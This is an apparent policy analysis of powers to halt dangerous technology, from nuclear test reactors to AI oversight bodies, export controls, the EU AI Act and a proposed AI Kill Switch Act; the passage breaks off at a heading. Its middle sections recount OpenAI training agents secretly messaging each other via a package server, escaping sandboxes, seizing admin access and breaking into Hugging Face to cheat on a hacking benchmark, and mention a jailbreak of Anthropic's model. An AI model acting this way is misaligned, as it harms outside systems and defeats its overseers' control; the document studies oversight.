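In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that let the Secretary of Energy approve some advanced reactor designs and projects, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Fires Democratic Commissioner*. One order set up a pilot programme that let private companies build test reactors outside the national laboratories with the Energy Department's authorization, without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In August the Department chose 11 projects from ten companies. The order aimed for at least three of the reactors to reach a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026, so the department judging their safety also had a deadline to meet.

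Good arguments support this route. The Department and its predecessors have built and run dozens of experimental reactors, often with designs the NRC has rarely seen. A small test reactor holds less radioactive material than a power station, and its results can give a later regulator real data instead of calculations.

The rule that should prevent abuse dates from 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. It requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license the Department of Energy's demonstration reactors if they supply an electric utility or are meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The pilot programme treats its reactors as research under the Department's control. The distinction between research and commercial demonstration is weak here, because the companies plan to sell these designs and will want to show customers that they work.

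The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board covers only defence facilities, so it does not fill the gap. The Department's approval can affect a later licence. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to create a faster path for designs that the Department has tested, and not to revisit risks that the Department has addressed. The NRC may therefore miss an error in the Department's review.

### Who should have the last word

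Critics sometimes underrate the case for letting elected leaders overrule safety bodies. Experts can estimate the chance of an accident, but they have no special right to decide how much risk the country should accept to win a war or build more power stations. Voters can remove a President but not a commissioner. The *Slaughter* majority argued that when power is exercised poorly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". It added that agencies independent of the President often end up more dependent on Congress, which is no less political.

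Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling leaves a President "with far greater power than ever before". Slaughter said it lets Presidents fire watchdogs "and replace them with lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

The majority's argument depends on voters knowing what the President decided. Voters can judge a President who signs an authorization for a dangerous launch, but they will find it much harder to judge one who, years before an accident, fired a reactor regulator without naming any decision the regulator got wrong.

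An unspoken threat of dismissal can make a veto no more effective than advice. If fear of being fired leads the reviewer in the earlier example to drop half of all objections, 60% of unsafe activities go ahead, the same share as when a director ignores half of an adviser's warnings. The adviser's ignored warnings at least remain on file. A reviewer who drops an objection out of fear has approved the work, and people living nearby will assume that somebody checked it.

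A public override serves accountability better than a dismissal because it shows which official accepted a particular risk. Congress can require a President to give reasons for an override, as it did for urgent recommendations about the weapons plants. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop a President from firing the members of a board with binding powers instead of overriding them.

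## Safety committees inside AI companies

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a new model. The President cannot fire the committee's members, because they are directors of a private nonprofit. But the committee relies on the company for staff and information. The clearest statement of its power also covers only releases, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model it lost control of in 2026.

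### The committee and the 2025 agreements

OpenAI announced its safety committee in May 2024. The committee could delay a major release until OpenAI had resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for a February 2025 summit in Paris. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, and observers thought his departure made it more independent, as O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

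In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so that it could raise money more easily. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main terms for safety oversight at OpenAI. The company's safety committee stays with the nonprofit and reviews safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow the release. The committee's chair may not join the for-profit company's board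 but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors regularly get. In safety and security decisions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits.

On paper, the committee's power is stronger than that of any US advisory board. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreements. However, shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). This is a weak point because investors could remove a few directors who supported the committee too often, though the nonprofit would choose their replacements.

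### Whether the power reaches training and internal use

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee may stop a training run or the internal use of a model. The agreements do not fully define its powers but require them to match its practice before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, found that a September 2024 document apparently describes this practice, but OpenAI has not published the document. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained which actions it covers.

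The agreements do not make clear whether the committee can stop a training run. They could be read to make halting a release the most severe measure it can require, which would rule out stopping a run. They could also be read to allow it, since the committee's oversight includes development and pausing a run is a safety measure. The broader reading makes more sense, because there would be little point in overseeing development if the committee could require nothing until a model was ready for release. But in an emergency, a dispute over which reading is correct could delay the committee's attempt to stop a run.

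### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Many other times, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed the model.

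The delays that questions caused may be better evidence of the committee's power than the two formal requests. If a question can hold up a release, OpenAI must normally wait for the committee to finish its review. The committee makes the final decision on releases, including that of a model called Astra in September 2026, as Сизов reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026).

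The lack of pushback may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for short delays that the company's engineers already wanted. Kolter did not name the models or give the reasons, so his testimony does not show whether the committee has ever stopped something that OpenAI's managers were determined to do.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models for internal use only. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal server. The agents discovered that they could use this server to leave each other messages, and later to reach the internet.

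The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report on the incident with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
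| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | Traced an alert to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | Nothing reported |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Did not notice |
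| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests, connected them to the attack and announced it |
| 23–25 July | None reported | Shut down the main model and its relatives, locked up their weights and stopped related training |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorized channel, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. They were mostly trying to cheat by finding the answers to ExploitGym, a test that asks a model to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

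OpenAI's staff had enough information to stop the tests before the attack. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the server as an improvised message board. But when the server failed a week later, the leaders handling the failure did not know the board existed or understand why the messages mattered, according to OpenAI. They fixed the server, and the tests resumed. NASA had a similar problem before the Challenger launch, when the engineers' objection never reached the launch director.

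Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files, the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors that could have caught the agents earlier. This software reads the reasoning a model writes while it works and flags signs of cheating or sabotage. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some other safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a fair reason to turn off a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but a monitor that only watches would not have lowered the scores. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have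 alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### The committee's part in the incident

OpenAI has revealed very little about what the committee did. In July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The technical report, published on 26 August, ends with a short statement that the investigation and repairs went through OpenAI's usual safety governance, and describes the committee's oversight as independent. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May, the advice on 27 June or the decision to resume tests in July. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incident by the second week of September.

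This does not show that the committee failed, because it may not have known. But the incident shows the limits of a veto over releases. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so nobody would have needed to bring it to the committee for a release decision. The committee could have refused every release in 2026 without stopping these tests.

### Who paused the training and who restarted it

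After the break-in, OpenAI stopped the tests and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, the company announced early evidence that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also voluntarily told the White House, as an official there confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

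On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the company restarted the run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments paused. It also confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

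These announcements use "we" throughout and do not name the person or body that ordered the pause or approved the restart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, so the leadership probably made both decisions, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. No public document shows that the group was consulted about either decision or approved it.

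The restart needed an outside check more than the pause did. Pausing a run costs a company money, so it has little reason to pause without good cause. When it decides whether to restart, it is judging its own repairs while each extra day costs it money. OpenAI had set sensible conditions for restarting, including smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and more evidence that the models would act as intended. But it has not named anyone independent who confirmed that it had met those conditions. FirstEnergy, by contrast, needed the regulator's approval to reopen Davis-Besse.

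OpenAI's written rules gave little help with the decision. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for severe risks, calls for the company to stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical level, according to Not For Private Gain. The framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so the company had to work out Astra's safeguards while developing the model. On 18 August it promised to revise the framework.

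In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new laws. California can fine the company for violating this framework, but the framework mostly covers models that OpenAI offers to customers, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. The rules with legal penalties would therefore have barely applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face.

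### New rules for stopping a run

The pause delayed OpenAI's most important research, and Axios wrote that it might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Monitoring now adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI also changed its response to alerts. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, as it is for a range safety officer who has lost all tracking data.

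OpenAI has also been building tools to find and halt tests anywhere in its systems, and it plans to end some tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. A tool called Control Room, announced on 9 November, can "track and stop AI workloads", according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. These measures should make it much easier for OpenAI's employees to end a dangerous test. OpenAI has not announced a similar way for the committee to stop tests, so the committee would have to ask those employees to act.

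### Staff, independence and information

Critics doubt that the committee could oversee the company properly even with clear authority. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that all the committee's members were part-time directors, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. The nonprofit had hired staff for grants and general operations, but had no chief executive. Nine of its ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who ran companies that were customers.

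OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent. Under the 2025 agreements, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract for this support is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his testimony may mean less than the critics think, but "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description of a body that can halt the company's releases.

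The lack of staff is probably the most serious of these problems. Part-time directors can make good decisions if somebody investigates for them, as the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board do for its members. A committee without investigators has to rely mostly on the company's own tests and summaries. It is also unclear how much expertise the company still has. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

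The nonprofit can fire the company's directors, but the two boards overlap so much that nearly all of the nonprofit's directors would be voting on themselves and their colleagues. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, noted this when the attorneys general approved the restructuring. It also reported a former employee's view that the directors' legal duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

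OpenAI has since strengthened the committee by adding Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback. He joined the committee and the nonprofit board on 9 September. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit board, and Christiano meets that condition as long as he stays off the company's board.

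Christiano is unlikely to be a lenient reviewer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. By the stopping rule explained earlier, a 4% chance of disaster justifies a stop if the loss averted is more than 24 times the loss from a needless stop. However, his estimate covers the whole industry, and a stop at OpenAI alone would avert only part of that loss.

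The committee has no investigators of its own, so it also needs employees who are willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had worked with outside groups in good faith and within the company's norms. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Whether or not OpenAI had good reasons to fire them, the committee will find it harder to learn about problems if safety researchers keep quiet.

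Outside assessors could supply some of the missing information. In September Altman promised independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Two months later, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce; the four organizations will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

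### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the company's board rather than its models. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, and Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of them over time. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, initially included Paul Christiano.

The trust cannot itself halt a release or a training run. If the trustees thought a run was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would have to instruct the chief executive. This process could change the company's whole direction, which OpenAI's committee cannot do by blocking one model, but it is far too slow for an emergency that develops over a weekend, as the attack on Hugging Face did. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders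 can also weaken the trust by changing its terms without the trustees' consent.

For several years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios. It argued that the world might be less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on.

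That argument has some force, because a pause by one company averts little of the danger if competitors would soon build the same model anyway. But every company can make it about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. OpenAI's pause also shows that a company can stop for a few weeks to repair a specific fault without losing its place among the leaders. Anthropic has said that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a similar pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its own models had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, although the OpenAI incident was larger and involved much more coordination between agents.

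### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI earlier shared a veto over major releases with Microsoft, its largest investor. Because Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its products, the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve those releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's new technology. It later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

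The test was small, and there is no evidence that it seriously harmed anyone. Microsoft may not have considered it a release. But a safety board would want to see a new model before it is tried on members of the public, and the board could not stop a test it did not know about. Microsoft already had a working copy of the model and its own computers to run it, so it needed nothing more from the board to begin.

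## Government powers to stop an AI model

A government can stop an AI model over the company's objection, whereas a company's safety board has only the authority the company gives it. The US government did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

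### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They shared the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations to use in defending computer systems.

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order required a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

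Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Department notify an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the item. The letter was written as a licence requirement, but it worked as a halt order because customers were already using the models.

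Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The evidence behind the order concerned a specific "jailbreak", or way past a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found could make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report but at first described the problem to Anthropic only verbally.

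Anthropic complied with the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and objected to it the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the jailbreak behind the directive was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a similar weakness, no leading developer could release a new one. The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

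Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled both models, he withdrew the controls on them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic described the terms in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised to let the government test some new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help write a voluntary industry standard. The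 Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### Was it a wrong stop?

Anthropic's later tests suggest that the order prevented little harm. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 did. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could have disputed these results. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

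Officials had a harder decision on 12 June, when they knew less. If the jailbreak had opened all of the model's hacking abilities to the public, every extra hour of access would have been dangerous, and a pause of a few days would have done little harm by comparison. If the freeze cost $500 million and a serious cyberattack with the model would have cost $10 billion, the stopping rule explained earlier would justify an order that averted the whole loss at any probability of attack above about 5%. If attackers could do most of the same damage with other models, so that the order averted only a tenth of the loss, the probability would have to exceed 33%. The freeze lasted more than two weeks, but the government could have asked Anthropic or its own testing centre to compare the models before it acted or within a day or two.

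For two weeks, the order also stopped organizations it was meant to protect from using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems, while attackers could still use every other model on the market.

The remedy didn't match the stated reason either. A classifier that blocks a type of request does not check whether the user works for Chinese intelligence. If the danger came from a few hostile governments, it is hard to see why the order covered every Canadian. Commerce probably chose export law because it could be used within hours, not because the problem was mainly about exports.

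On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another AI developer released its newest models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the government's request, without an order. The developer called it a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for cooperating with the government on releases, but companies now knew what might happen if they declined. FirstEnergy had faced similar pressure at Davis-Besse.

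### Whether using a model is an export

Export law normally covers things that cross a border, but it also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company gives a foreign national controlled technology in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The June order depended heavily on these "deemed exports".

Access to Fable 5 is difficult to treat as a deemed export, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology. According to Mayer Brown, three of the Department's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software on someone else's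 computers as outside export control. Congress has been considering a bill to give the Department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the Department already had that power.

The Department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a foreign company can extract much of a model's ability this way, remote access resembles a transfer. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to working backwards from a finished program to its source code. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rules on deemed exports do not treat the finished program as a release.

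The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another approach, treating a model's individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. The letter instead covered the models themselves and named no item that anyone might build with their help.

So the Department had a weak case for barring ordinary foreign users and a much better one for barring foreign employees who handled the weights. Members of Congress raised some of these problems on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military intelligence finding and whether the Department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology.

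An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Export control decisions are largely exempt from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger must generally show that the Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The Department withdrew the controls a week after the customer sued, which probably left the court little to decide.

### What export law cannot stop

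The June order did not prohibit U.S. citizens and permanent residents from using Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A company that verified users' citizenship or residency status could have kept serving them, so companies now have a reason to build such a system. If they do, a similar order would block much less use of a model.

Training a model inside the United States is not an export. The government could make training harder by requiring licences for foreign engineers who handle the weights, which might halt work for a while at a laboratory that employs many of them. But a developer that employed only US citizens could continue training, and could use the model internally, without a licence. A secret government project would probably be in this position.

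LawAI, a research group on AI law, argued that even if the June decision was justified, the government had been caught by surprise and improvised with powers designed for other purposes. LawAI wanted Congress to pass a proper law as soon as possible; the European Union already has one.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and places extra duties on providers of the most powerful ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office.

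The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk. It can also make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it from customers who already have it.

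Before requiring any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises legally binding. Such a rule would have made FirstEnergy's promises at Davis-Besse more useful, because the regulator would have had to write them down precisely.

A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days of revenue, which is enough to matter, though a company in close competition might pay it to keep an important model on sale. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

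These powers are far broader than a US export order, and the Commission has to give reasons for using them. It also moves slowly. By mid-October it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). One subject was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

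In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that might open that month or slip to January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). By then almost five months had passed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a reasonable amount of time to decide whether a company broke the law, but it would be too long to stop an attack in progress.

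### Does the research exemption cover dangerous tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider puts it on the market or into service. Lawyers quoted in October thought this meant the Commission had no power over the two companies' tests, because the agents had escaped during testing.

There are at least two arguments for applying the Act before a model is released. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything a company did before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

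The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could rule out a test that ends with agents inside another company's servers. This argument is weaker, because the Act seems to mean trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to attack outsiders.

The first argument is good enough to support an investigation, particularly since both companies sell other powerful models in Europe and had to assess their risks. It helps less with stopping a dangerous internal model, because the Commission cannot withdraw a product from the market if the company never put it there. The Commission would have to rely on its power to make a provider reduce a serious risk, and the company would answer that the Act did not yet apply to that model.

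Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to the European market. Even if the Commission got everything it sought, an American company could stop serving Europe and keep training and using the same model at home.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model. It is the most detailed proposal in Washington for a shutdown power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

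The proposal would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and other essential systems, and would update these definitions every year.

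Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running and to cut off some or all of its users. They would report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary could issue an order after determining that such an incident had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of four things would count:

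- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

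A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. Because the company's own staff would carry out the shutdown, officials would then check that it had been done, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights would let investigators work out what had gone wrong, though it would also leave the dangerous model in storage.

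The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime, much as a reactor owner must obey an immediately effective NRC order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the model would stay off. Before an order is issued, by contrast, the model keeps running if the overseer does nothing. The company would have 60 days to take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington.

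The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. But if a company earned more than about $7.3 billion a year from the model, the fine would be less than the revenue it would lose by switching the model off. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and a company would find it much harder to treat defying a judge's order as a business expense.

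### What the bill would miss

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the incident that helped draw attention to it. The Act covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that OpenAI's agents began their attack during a test, using an unreleased model.

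Timing explains part of this, since the drafters could not have had the case in mind. The published draft is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose, because companies should test whether a model will try to resist being shut down, and they would run fewer such tests if a bad result could lead to a federal shutdown order.

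The drafters could keep that protection and close the gap by ending the exclusion once a model gets out of the test environment. The bill already defines red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, as happening in a "controlled environment", so a government lawyer could argue that OpenAI's test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", and leaving a judge to interpret the phrase during an emergency would be risky.

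A bigger problem is that the bill's text allows an order only after an incident has occurred, although Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to stop an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The NRC, by contrast, can act before anything has gone wrong. If a company's own tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary could not issue an order until something else happened that qualified as an incident.

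The bill also does not list stopping a training run among the actions a company must be able to take. The Secretary could order any "proportionate" action and might argue that this includes pausing training, but the company would have grounds to object.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats elected him to the fourth-highest post in their leadership in November, which should at least help the bill in January, when they take control of the House.

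### Other plans in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill in the US House, focuses on identifying dangers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July to create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. It grew out of a June draft that relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

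As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of an alternative that would keep state laws that protect people better than federal law does. No bill text had followed by late November.

Senate negotiators from both parties discussed giving the government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The plan would also have overridden state AI laws. Rozen (2026) reported on 14 September, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, that companies would have had to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. This requirement would have put the burden of proof on the developer, as reactor licensing does.

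Public alarm had risen the week before, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the alarm did not produce a deal. By 29 September the senators' talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

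### California's November recommendations

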